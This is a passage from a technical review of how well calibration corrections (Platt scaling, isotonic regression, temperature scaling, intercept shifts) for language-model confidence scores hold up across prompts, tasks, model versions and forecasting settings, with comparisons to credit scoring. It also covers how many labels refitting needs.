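| Correction | Used on | Fitted under the same prompt | Fitted under the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | Bare question | 0.196 | 0.320 |
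| Platt scaling | Bare question | 0.200 | 0.328 |
| Isotonic regression | Original prompt | 0.170 | 0.319 |
| Platt scaling | Original prompt | 0.170 | 0.219 |

Ignoring the scores and always predicting 50% would get 0.25, which is better than three of the four transferred corrections. The transferred correction was worse in all 20 combinations, for both methods and in both directions.

Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding it to the question raised the average token score from 0.185 to 0.562, probably because a model without this instruction is more likely to start a full sentence than to start with a bare name. The effect also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller for multiple-choice questions where both prompts already required a single letter. On those questions, the ECE changed by at most 0.057 for four of the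 five models, but by up to 0.343 for the fifth.

Xia and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that most confidence signals change little when the instruction is reworded. They tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models with four sets of questions, and phrased the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer". For each question, they computed the standard deviation of the confidence across the wordings that led to equivalent answers. On science questions, this standard deviation averaged 0.01 for stated confidence and 0.06 for the likelihood of the answer's tokens.

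The two results are compatible. Xia and colleagues asked for a short answer in all ten of their instructions, so none of the instructions includes the change that had the largest effect in Kim and Kang's experiment. They also varied only the wording of the request for the answer. In a further test on nine models, they varied the request for the confidence instead. Across seven versions, they asked for a probability on one of three scales, for "confidence" or "certainty", or for a phrase between "Almost No Chance" and "Almost Certain". The average standard deviation of the stated confidence was then 0.10, compared with 0.03 when only the request for the answer varied. For the smallest model it was 0.25.

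A score can be stable just because it hardly ever changes. Xia and colleagues therefore measured how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence on science questions, the difference was only 0.03.

This measure has a weakness too, because it depends on the scale of the scores. Platt scaling moved the token-likelihood scores closer together, which reduced the difference from 0.17 to 0.04, but they ranked the answers as well as before, with an unchanged AUC of 0.68.

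There is less evidence on more recent commercial models. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions in two wordings. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88, which leaves about a quarter of the variation in one set unexplained by the other. Correlation also doesn't detect a change in level. If one wording raised every score by ten points, the correlation would be perfect, but a correction fitted to the other wording would be wrong.

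To measure the effect of wording, Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and repeated the self-check with a paraphrase, or by asking for the probability that the answer was *wrong*. The scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average. If a company showed users only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the new wording alone would change whether it showed 4% to 9% of answers.

A developer can keep the request for confidence fixed, much as a lender can keep its application form the same. The rest of the prompt is harder to control because it includes whatever the user has written, and it grows as the conversation continues. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reviews evidence that models stay confident in long conversations even as they lose track of what was said earlier.

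### Regions with opposite errors

Even with a fixed prompt, answers with the same confidence can differ in accuracy, as the easy and hard tasks scored 0.9 did in the earlier example. In that example, the analyst already knew which tasks were hard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such groups without knowing them beforehand.

Their method learns a map of the inputs that places cases with similar errors close together. At each point on the map, it subtracts the score from the outcome for each neighbouring case and averages the results. The model is overconfident where this average is negative and underconfident where it is positive. To keep the method from fitting noise, a penalty discourages maps that leave cases with too few neighbours.

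The first test of the method used simulated data with three groups of cases, whose true log-odds were one unit below the score's log-odds, equal to them, or one unit above. Among cases with a score of 0.70, the true chances are 46%, 70% and 86%. If the groups are equally common at that score, 68% of these cases have outcome 1, so the calibration curve looks almost perfect. The method's estimates of the score's errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors, although the method had no information about the groups.

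Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 base models on four benchmarks, two of general knowledge, one of medical questions and one of human preferences between two replies. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, a binless version of the ECE was at least 0.06 higher in the worst region than overall. These regions contained 41% of the test cases on average.

Isotonic regression and temperature scaling lowered the error over all cases, but their effect was much less consistent within individual regions, and they often made well-calibrated regions worse. This is expected, because both corrections use only the score. A local correction based on the map reduced the error in both kinds of region without making the rest worse. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was largest where the errors varied most across the inputs.

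The comparison somewhat favours the local correction, because the same map both defined the regions and supplied the corrections. But the error was measured against outcomes from held-out cases, so the regions were not just noise in the training data. The results also cover only base models, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose because their scores are more spread out than those of the instruction-tuned models most people use.

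In several model families, the errors varied more across inputs in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest this may be because capabilities improve unevenly, so confidence becomes accurate in some areas and not in others. If so, a correction fitted on the whole workload will not necessarily become safer as models improve.

### Who decides what is correct?

Regulators require banks to adjust their older data when the definition of default changes. No regulator requires a similar adjustment for language models, although the definition of a correct answer can change just as easily.

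The rule for marking answers correct has a large effect on measured accuracy. Kim and Kang normally counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. When they required an exact match instead, average accuracy on three of their datasets fell from 49.3% to 38.7%. Probabilities corrected under the first rule would therefore be about 11 points too high on average under the second, even with the same model, questions and answers. An odds shift might not fix this, because a strict rule mostly penalises long-winded answers, which may be more common at some scores than at others.

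Reference answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Meyer and colleagues hand-checked every answer that automatic matching had marked wrong. One was "Hazell", where the reference was "James Hazell". Another correctly gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors eight Grand Slam titles, but the reference listed ten. After they corrected such cases and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% and Sonnet's from 88% to 91.9%. Without these corrections, the model appears overconfident because its confident answers are marked wrong. The audit could only raise accuracy, since it did not look for wrong answers marked correct.

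Another language model often grades longer answers. Meyer and colleagues had Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia. Sonnet 5 marked 20 as contradicted, and a human check overturned 15 of these verdicts. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether answers matched the reference. If a company grades answers this way and the grader is updated, the measured accuracy of the model being graded can change even though that model has not.

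Sometimes the outcome is a person's preference, and there is no fact to check it against. In the preference benchmark that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used, outcome 1 means that a human annotator preferred the first of two replies. Different annotators, or the same annotators with new instructions, would produce different outcomes.

A company that notices the grading rule has changed can grade the old answers it has stored under the new rule and refit the correction at once. This is easier than the equivalent remedy in lending.

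### How often the model changes

Outcomes can be collected faster for language models than for default models. Shen's models took at most 2.55 seconds per question on a laptop, so they could answer a 200-question calibration set with known answers in under nine minutes, while a lender needs at least a year to see which borrowers default. A language model may be replaced in less time than that. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* lists Claude 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.6 among recent releases, and Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 had followed by autumn 2026. Claude 3 came out in March 2024, so there were at least eight versions in just over two and a half years, or one every four to five months. An analyst who had to wait 12 months for outcomes would get them two or three versions too late.

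Very few studies measure how confidence changes from one version of a model to the next, and developers' reports don't supply the missing data. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* examined the reports on major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6. None of the reports it lists included a calibration measure, although GPT-4's report showed calibration curves.

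Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probabilities became more closely related from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the relation weakened and the two signals moved further apart. This evidence is indirect, since comparing the signals with each other doesn't show whether either became better calibrated. It does suggest that an update can strengthen or weaken the relation between them.

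Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a specific task, can have large effects too. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well seven confidence signals ranked answers by quality, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On a reading-comprehension task, average token probability rose from 0.064 to 0.364 after one pass through the training data. Another signal fell from 0.094 to −0.238 by the end of training, so higher confidence went with worse answers. Correcting that signal would require reversing its order, which Platt scaling can do with a negative slope but temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't.

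Providers also change their services between releases. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The questions asked for judgements about policy, so there were no correct answers and the study can't measure calibration. But it found three changes in the services that shifted the judgements and left little or no trace in the interface:

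- Mistral's chatbot changed in the middle of the month, and its judgements remained different until the end.
- Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral judgements on five days in the week before Opus 5.5 came out.
- Claude Sonnet 5 usually said that its knowledge ended in January 2026, but on six days it said August 2026. Its judgements changed on exactly those days.

A developer who uses a fixed model version through an API has more control than Vasilyev had in the consumer apps, at least until the provider retires that version. Someone using the chat interface may not know which model produced a given score, so they can't be sure that a correction was fitted to answers from the same model it is now applied to.

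## Does a correction fitted on one task or model work on another?

A correction fitted on one task or model does not work reliably on another. It has sometimes removed most of the error and sometimes made the scores far worse. Kim and Kang's corrections failed even when only the prompt changed. When the task or model changes, the result depends mostly on how wrong the raw scores were in each setting.

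Almost all of this evidence comes from comparing different tasks at about the same time, whereas a lender compares the same portfolio in different years. Language models that forecast dated events come closest to the lender's situation.

### The lender's corrections on mathematics questions

The most direct test comes from Ma and colleagues at RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute. They applied the standard corrections used in lending to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered mathematics questions from three datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, SVAMP contains simpler ones, and GSMHard repeats problems from GSM8K with much larger numbers. They fitted each correction on 700 to 7,473 questions and tested it on 300 to 1,319 others.

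The study compares six confidence signals: four averages of token probabilities, a self-check, and a measure of how much the answer's probabilities vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. The transfer test uses only the average probability of the tokens in the final numerical answer. This signal is badly saturated, because a model that makes a reasoning mistake still copies out the resulting number with near certainty. Averaging over the whole response, including the reasoning, gave a lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

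When the fitting and test questions came from the same dataset, both corrections lowered the ECE of the answer score in all 15 combinations. Isotonic regression cut it by 38% to 96% and temperature scaling by 20% to 85%. These are the ECEs for the two models in the transfer test, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | No correction | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
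|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| Llama, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.091 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 93.8% | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.131 |

Corrections were less dependable for signals that were already nearly right. Across all six signals, isotonic regression raised the ECE in 8 of 90 cases, all of which started with an ECE of 0.055 or lower. Liu's corrections for ad clicks often did harm in the same situation.

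Ma and colleagues then applied the corrections unchanged to the other dataset or the other model. The next table shows the change in ECE compared with no correction, so a minus sign means an improvement. (The paper's heading for the last column is "Platt", but the method for this signal is temperature scaling.)

| Correction fitted on | Used on | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
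| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | about 0 | about 0 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

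Nine of the 16 transfers lowered the ECE, five raised it and two made almost no difference. Corrections fitted on the easier dataset, GSM8K, helped on the harder one, GSMHard. All five increases occurred on GSM8K and were at least 0.189. Three came from corrections fitted on GSMHard, and two from using Qwen's corrections on Llama's answers.

### Why the direction matters

Ma and colleagues conclude that a correction depends on both the difficulty of the dataset and the model's distribution of scores. They do not work out how much each contributes, but their figures are enough for a rough estimate.

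When the model stays the same, whether a correction works on another task depends mostly on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Llama's average confidence is about 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.97 on the harder GSMHard, although its accuracy is 47 points lower on GSMHard. Its confidence is therefore about 0.17 too high on GSM8K and 0.62 too high on GSMHard. Subtracting the GSM8K error from the GSMHard scores would leave them about 0.46 too high, and the reverse would leave the GSM8K scores too low by the same amount.

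By this arithmetic, the two transfers are equally bad. The actual ECEs after isotonic regression were 0.413 on GSMHard and 0.355 on GSM8K. The transfer to GSMHard left the larger error, and it counts as an improvement only because the raw scores there were so far off. A correction fitted on GSMHard itself would have reduced the ECE to 0.064.

The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb. A correction that mainly moves all scores by a similar amount helps in a new setting only if the scores there are wrong in the same direction and by more than half the size of the correction. Liu's rule for predicting harmful corrections is based on the same idea.

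The rule fails when the correction is fitted on another model. On GSM8K, Llama's scores are too high by 0.17 and Qwen's by 0.06, so a correction fitted on Qwen should help Llama a little. Instead, isotonic regression raised Llama's ECE to 0.624. The correction almost certainly gave every one of Llama's answers a probability of 20%, because that would produce exactly the four values in the paper's appendix: an ECE of 0.624 and a Brier score of 0.534 on GSM8K, and an ECE of 0.150 and a Brier score of 0.250 on GSMHard.

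The likely reason is that nearly all of Qwen's scores are indistinguishable from 1. The few answers with slightly lower scores probably tended to be wrong, so isotonic regression gave those scores a low probability. Llama's scores are close to 1 but slightly lower than most of Qwen's, so they all fall in the range to which the correction fitted on Qwen gives a low probability.

Temperature scaling failed in a different way. With Qwen's temperature, Llama's ECE on GSM8K was 0.824, the same as its accuracy, so the corrected confidence was close to zero for nearly every answer. The two-outcome formula given earlier could not do this, because it never moves a score across 50%. But for answer tokens, the temperature presumably divides the model's raw output for every possible token. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a high temperature can spread the probability until each token's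 share is close to zero.

Suppose the raw output for the chosen token is 24 units above that for each of the others. Its probability is then over 99.999%. Llama's fitted temperature of 1.82 lowers this to 81%, close to the model's accuracy of 82%. Using Qwen's temperature of 3.90 instead lowers it to 0.4%, because the small probabilities of all the other tokens now add up to almost 1. When applied to Qwen, Llama's temperature is too low to move the scores noticeably away from 1, which is consistent with the table showing no change.

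A correction can also lower ECE by luck. The largest improvement in the table, −0.527, came from a correction that gave Llama's answers an average probability of just under 50%. This was about 10 points too high on GSMHard, and the same correction was about 35 points too low on GSM8K.

The test covers only two small models, two datasets and the most saturated type of signal. A score averaged over the whole response might transfer better. The change in accuracy is also much larger than most lenders face. In the LendingClub data, the default rate rose by less than 8 percentage points in three years.

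### Temperature scaling on a new subject

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested temperature scaling on larger changes of subject and format. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had been trained on human preferences, and such training often makes models overconfident. The test questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. The fitting data for the in-domain test were other questions from the same benchmarks, while those for the out-of-domain test came from Alpaca, a general collection of questions and answers.

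| Model | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from same benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

(The in-domain test used a different sample of questions, so small differences between its column and the others mean little.)

The temperature fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse for two models. It helped OLMo about as much as the matched temperature did, but removed only a fifth of Mistral's error. An analyst with only the Alpaca data could not have predicted which of these results to expect for a given model.

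Jin and colleagues therefore propose to change the model rather than correct its scores. Their method fine-tunes a model to spread its probability over more answers, while a second objective preserves its performance on the training task. Training this way on Alpaca lowered the ECE of all four models on the multiple-choice questions, to between 0.038 and 0.105. It also reduced accuracy, by 2.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.2 for Mistral. When matched data were available, plain temperature scaling gave all four models a lower ECE without changing their answers.

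### Confidence trained into the model

A more ambitious approach is to train a model to state better probabilities in the first place. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence twice, before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the model can only judge the question, so the training reward was highest when its confidence matched the share of correct answers across several attempts. After reasoning, it has a particular answer to judge, so the reward depended on whether that answer was correct.

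Training used 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues then tested the confidence stated after reasoning on other mathematics problems and on three unfamiliar sets: graduate-level science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and short factual questions chosen to be hard (SimpleQA). The table gives the ECE before and after calibration training:

| Test questions | 7B model: before | After | 30B model: before | After |
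|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.399 |

The ECE fell in every case, a much better record than the transferred corrections had. Training can also improve the ranking of answers, which an increasing correction cannot do. The smaller model's AUC rose from 0.644 to 0.806 on mathematics but barely changed on GPQA (0.584 to 0.585).

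But the error was larger on unfamiliar questions in all six cases, though only slightly for the larger model on GPQA. On SimpleQA both models got about 5% of the answers right, and an ECE of 0.3 to 0.4 means that their average confidence was roughly 35% to 45%. A company that relied on the mathematics result would greatly overestimate the models' accuracy on such questions. The study compares only training methods, so it does not show how Platt scaling of the original model would have performed on the same questions.

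Choosing between methods by their calibration on familiar questions can favor the one that transfers worse. Finlay and colleagues trained a second version with the two rewards swapped, so that the confidence after reasoning had to match the success rate on the question. On mathematics, the two 7B versions were almost equally well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.028 for the original and 0.024 for the swapped version. On SimpleQA, the ECE was 0.296 for the original and 0.529 for the swapped version.

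### When a correction removes a useful error

The models discussed so far were mostly overconfident, but image classifiers can start out underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, fitted four types of correction for such classifiers on ordinary photographs, then applied them to photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as fog or snow, at five levels of severity.

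The corrections worked well on ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt, a recent classifier, from 0.094 to 0.016. The corrections also helped recent models when the damage was mild. But for EVA, another recent classifier, every correction made calibration worse at the two highest levels of damage. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5.

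This probably happened because two errors had been cancelling out. EVA's confidence was too low on ordinary photographs, so the correction raised it. But damage to a photograph lowers a classifier's accuracy by more than it lowers its confidence. Without the correction, EVA's low confidence partly offset this effect, and its calibration even improved as the photographs got worse. The correction removed that offset. Older classifiers, which were less underconfident to begin with, generally still benefited from correction.

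The more flexible corrections, isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves, did best on ordinary photographs. They lost their advantage as the damage increased, and temperature scaling sometimes beat them on the most damaged photographs. This is consistent with the tendency of flexible corrections to overfit.

### Forecasts of dated events

Language models that forecast events are the closest match to credit scoring, because the forecaster has to wait for the outcome. An example is forecasting whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. Here the score is the model's probability that the event will happen, and outcome 1 means that it does.

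*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater, an investment firm. Several copies of a language model search the news and make independent forecasts. Another copy looks into their disagreements and produces a single probability. The last step is Platt scaling with no intercept and a slope of √3 (about 1.73), equivalent to a temperature of 0.58. It turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. Alur and colleagues consider this necessary because language models tend to hedge towards 50%.

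The researchers took the slope from earlier work on combining forecasts, to avoid fitting it too closely to one benchmark. For comparison, they also fitted corrections to resolved questions from either the same benchmark (ForecastBench) or a different one. Without a correction, the Brier score on ForecastBench was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed slope | Fitted on same benchmark | Fitted on other benchmark |
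|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Platt scaling kept about half of its improvement when the fitting questions came from the other benchmark, and isotonic regression kept about a seventh. The fixed slope, which needed no outcomes, did almost as well as the best fitted correction. For a lender, the equivalent would be using the slope from another bank's model, which can work only if both models are wrong in the same way.

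In a later paper from the same laboratory, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same slope to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with access to a news search. This time it made the forecasts worse, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on 1,587 ForecastBench questions dated from 10 May to 5 July 2026.

One would expect this if the newer forecasts were less hedged, because the correction turns a well-calibrated 70% into 81%. But the forecasting system and the mix of questions had both changed since the first study, so the passage of time may not have contributed. The increase is also small, and Yuan and colleagues did not test whether it could be due to chance.

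The mix of questions matters because forecasters make different errors on different kinds of questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that its forecasting model tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of statistics. The paper proposes Platt scaling with a shared slope and a separate intercept for each of nine sources, much as a lender might calibrate each segment of its portfolio separately.

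#### Corrections that use only past outcomes

A lender can fit a correction only on outcomes it already knows, but the fitted corrections for the AIA Forecaster used, for each question, the outcomes of all the others in the benchmark, including any that became known later. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, went through 4,974 resolved questions by date and used only outcomes available at the time of each forecast. Their system combined a market, crowd or statistical forecast with those of four language models, then applied isotonic regression once at least 150 earlier forecasts had known outcomes.

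The result had a Brier score 3.35% lower than the market, crowd or statistical forecast had after its own recalibration. This supports the procedure as a whole but does not show how much of the gain came from recalibrating. The language models also made their forecasts in retrospect, with training data that ended at least 31 days before each question's date.

Even with this careful design, the known outcomes at any given time overrepresent short-term questions, because questions that resolve quickly enter the fitting data first. Lenders know this problem well. The LendingClub release, which left out loans that were still being repaid, had a similar bias.

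In *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, the study whose data most resemble a lender's records, Zając and Dyrek (2026) asked a model the same question every week. They gave the week's headlines to Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, and asked whether the Nasdaq-100 share index would be lower four weeks later. They evaluated up to 88 weeks, starting in January 2025, after tests suggested that Jev's knowledge of events ended in late 2024.

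Jev's forecasts of the probability that the index would fall averaged 48%, but it fell in only 38% of cases, and the ECE was 0.10. Zając and Dyrek tried three corrections, each using only information available at the time. One was an intercept shift that moved the average log-odds of the forecasts so far to match how often the index had fallen since 1990, which was about 37% of the time. This turns a forecast of 50% into roughly 39%, and it lowered the ECE to 0.015. The other two, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, were refitted each week on all known outcomes and made the forecasts worse.

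The lender's method of adjusting to a target rate had practical value here. In a simulated investment strategy that used the forecasts to decide how much to invest, the shift raised the annual return from 3.1% to 14.5%, though holding an index fund returned 15.3%. Jev could not predict the market's direction better than the historical rate did, so the shift mainly replaced uninformative forecasts with slightly varying versions of that rate. It also worked because the rate of decline in the test period happened to be close to its long-run average.

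Platt scaling and isotonic regression had very little data. They started after 26 weekly outcomes, but each outcome covered four weeks and overlapped with its neighbours, so together they held only about as much independent information as six or seven separate four-week periods.

### No long record of a deployed model

Even the Nasdaq study does not show how a model's confidence changes in use. Zając and Dyrek sent all their questions about the index's direction to one version of Jev on a single day in October 2026, although the dates of the outcomes span almost two years.

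No published study appears to have followed one deployed language model's confidence and accuracy over many months. Vasilyev's daily records cover only 30 days, and the questions have no correct answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) measures drift between the turns of a conversation rather than over months.

Such a study would be hard to run. It would need new questions each month, because later models may have seen the old ones in training. The questions would also have to be equally difficult each month, or a change in accuracy might only reflect a change in the questions. The model would also have to stay available. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which tests forecasts of whether cancer trials will be completed, could repeat an earlier run with only three of its four models. The name that had referred to one version of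 Gemini now referred to a newer one, Gemini 3.6 Flash. DeepSeek was still available, but its forecasts for the same trials had a correlation of only 0.60 to 0.67 between the two runs. Changes to the prompts and to the program that read the replies may explain part of that difference.

Without such records, tests between tasks can stand in for one part of the problem, a change in the workload. They show whether a correction depends on the type of question and suggest how large the error could become. The full switch from GSM8K to GSMHard is an extreme case. If GSMHard questions instead grew from none to 10% of the workload, Llama's accuracy would fall from 82.4% to 77.7%. Because Llama's scores are so similar on both datasets, a correction fitted on GSM8K would then give probabilities about 5 points too high on average.

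Tests that apply one model's correction to another also show how a model update could affect a correction, though a new version may resemble its predecessor more than Qwen resembles Llama. A developer who has both versions can check the effect directly by applying the old correction to the new version's answers.

Neither kind of test can show how quickly a workload changes, how often a provider alters a model without notice, or whether an error measured in March will still be there in April.

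## How many fresh labels are needed, and what can be done without them?

Corrections from other tasks and models are unreliable, so the safest remedy is to fit a new one on recent answers, which someone has to grade. A random sample of about 100 graded answers is usually enough to refit Platt scaling. A few dozen can correct for a large change in accuracy. Some methods need no new *labels* (known outcomes, such as a grader's verdict that an answer is correct), but each relies on an assumption that only labels could confirm.

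### Labels and parameters

The more numbers a correction has to estimate, the more labels it needs. As a rough guide:

| Random labels from the new period | Correction | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50 | Intercept only | 1 |
| About 100 | Platt scaling | 2 |
| 1,000 or more | Isotonic regression, if it beats Platt scaling on held-out labels | One per step |

An intercept shift uses every label to estimate one number. If 65 of 100 answers are correct, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.65 × 0.35/100), or about 5 percentage points. Isotonic regression estimates a separate value for each step. If the same 100 answers are split into ten steps with ten answers each, each value has a standard error of about 15 points.

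With 1,000 labels, those ten steps would have standard errors of about 5 points. But isotonic regression also adds steps as the data grow, so its typical error falls only with the cube root of the number of labels, while Platt scaling's falls with the square root. Halving the error takes about eight times as many labels for isotonic regression and four times as many for Platt scaling. With many labels, isotonic regression is still worth trying because it can fit increasing curves that Platt scaling can't.

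The hard part of Platt scaling is the slope. Its standard error is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}(a)\approx\frac{1}{d\,\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $p$ the accuracy and $d$ the standard deviation of the scores' log-odds. With an accuracy of 65% and $d=1$, the standard error is 0.21 for 100 labels and 0.47 for 20. If the true slope is 1, a fit on 20 labels could easily give 0.3 or 1.7, so it is better to leave the slope alone and move only the intercept. Saturated scores make this worse. If nearly all scores are close together and $d$ is only 0.3, even 100 labels leave a standard error of 0.7.

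With 20 labels, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 11 points, so adjusting the intercept is likely to help only if accuracy has changed by more than that.

### Tests with small samples

Pinocchio (2026) is a model that estimates whether another language model's answer is correct. Its inputs are the question, the answer, and the names of the model and the benchmark, so it also works for models that can be reached only through a text interface. To test it on unfamiliar subjects, its developers did the following for each of four groups of subjects: they left the group out of the training data, then fitted a correction to about 100 graded answers from it. Platt scaling cut the pooled ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.080.

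The gain was smaller where the scores were already better calibrated. For three models whose answers the developers had used in training, the average ECE was 0.096, and 100 labels per model reduced it to about 0.06 with either method. Pinocchio also ranked answers less well on the unfamiliar subjects, and the corrections could not fix that.

The most detailed evidence on label counts comes from Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. They studied Laya, a model that takes a text and a list of options, such as categories for a support ticket, and returns a probability for each option. Their recipe has five steps:

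1. Measure the ECE separately for each type of question.
2. Check which types are overconfident or underconfident by more than chance would explain.
3. Fit a correction for each type.
4. Test it on items that were not used in the fit.
5. Write the correction into the model's settings and choose a confidence threshold for answering.

The first step matters because Laya's errors cancelled out when the question types were pooled. Its confidence was 22 points too high on questions with 12 options and 5 points too low on questions with three to five options. The ECE over all 1,065 test items was 0.073, while the average ECE over the four types of question was 0.143. Using a single temperature for all of them raised the pooled ECE to 0.173, because it was a compromise between types that needed opposite corrections.

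The second step needs labels of its own, since a small sample produces a high ECE even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Khan and Misri simulated this by drawing each outcome at random using Laya's stated probability. Chance alone could produce an ECE of about 0.05 for a type with 681 items and 0.20 for a type with 25, so the 0.154 observed for the smaller type was no evidence of miscalibration.

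They then limited the number of labels per type and recorded how many each correction needed to remove at least 35% of the average error:

| Correction | Labels needed per type |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 20 |
| Histogram binning (replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin) | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 |

The order matches the number of parameters. Temperature scaling gained little from further labels, with an average ECE of 0.089 at 10 labels per type and 0.078 at 320. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels and reached 0.046 at 320. Isotonic regression did not catch up with Platt scaling even when it used all the data, which is a reason to compare the two on held-out labels before choosing the more flexible one. (Only one type had 320 items to fit on, so the largest samples say little about the other three.)

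On the smallest type, isotonic regression gave every item a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A system that acts on confidence would treat those values as certainties.

These label counts are probably too low for real use. A language model wrote and labelled all the items, and the same generator produced the items for fitting and testing. When Khan and Misri held out each of their seven datasets in turn for testing, the average ECE with a temperature for each type was 0.099, compared with 0.073 under random splits. They did not test an intercept shift, so the results support simple corrections for small samples in general rather than that one in particular.

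A temperature fitted on few labels can also make calibration worse. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) fitted a temperature to 20 labelled answers from a particular mix of subjects, and it raised the ECE in all three of their tests. They chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on those 20 answers, but ECE measured on so few answers is mostly noise. Khan and Misri used a more stable criterion, choosing the temperature that made the observed outcomes most likely. Most of their improvement also came from a type of question with a very large error.

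### One correction or several?

Fitting a separate correction for each group divides the labels among the groups. With five groups, Platt scaling needs ten parameters, and 100 labels split evenly leave only 20 per group. One compromise is to share the slope across groups and fit an intercept for each, which takes six parameters.

In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared one *global* Platt scaling with several *local* ones, each fitted to an automatically formed group of similar cases. They tested 14 models on fixing bugs, repairing security flaws and revising code in response to reviewers' comments. Local scaling was better overall, with the clearest gain on reviewers' comments and smaller gains on the two repair tasks. They did not test isotonic regression or histogram binning, because they considered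 the usual benchmarks for these tasks too small for such flexible methods.

The choice of confidence signal also mattered, and the minimum token probability was the best of the five signals on all three tasks. A code revision mostly repeats existing code, so an average over all tokens can hide the one doubtful edit. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.30, the geometric mean is still 0.98, whereas the minimum is 0.30. Changing the signal requires no additional labels.

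### The lender's intercept shift on a language model

Suppose a company fitted a correction when its language model was 82% accurate. Later it grades 100 random new answers, and 65 are correct. The lender's formula for a new base rate multiplies the odds of every corrected probability by

$$k=\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.82/0.18}\approx 0.41$$

A probability of 0.90 has odds of 9, which become 3.67, or a probability of 0.79. The last column of the table shows the result if the true accuracy is two standard errors below or above 65%:

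| Old corrected probability | New probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.29 to 0.49 |

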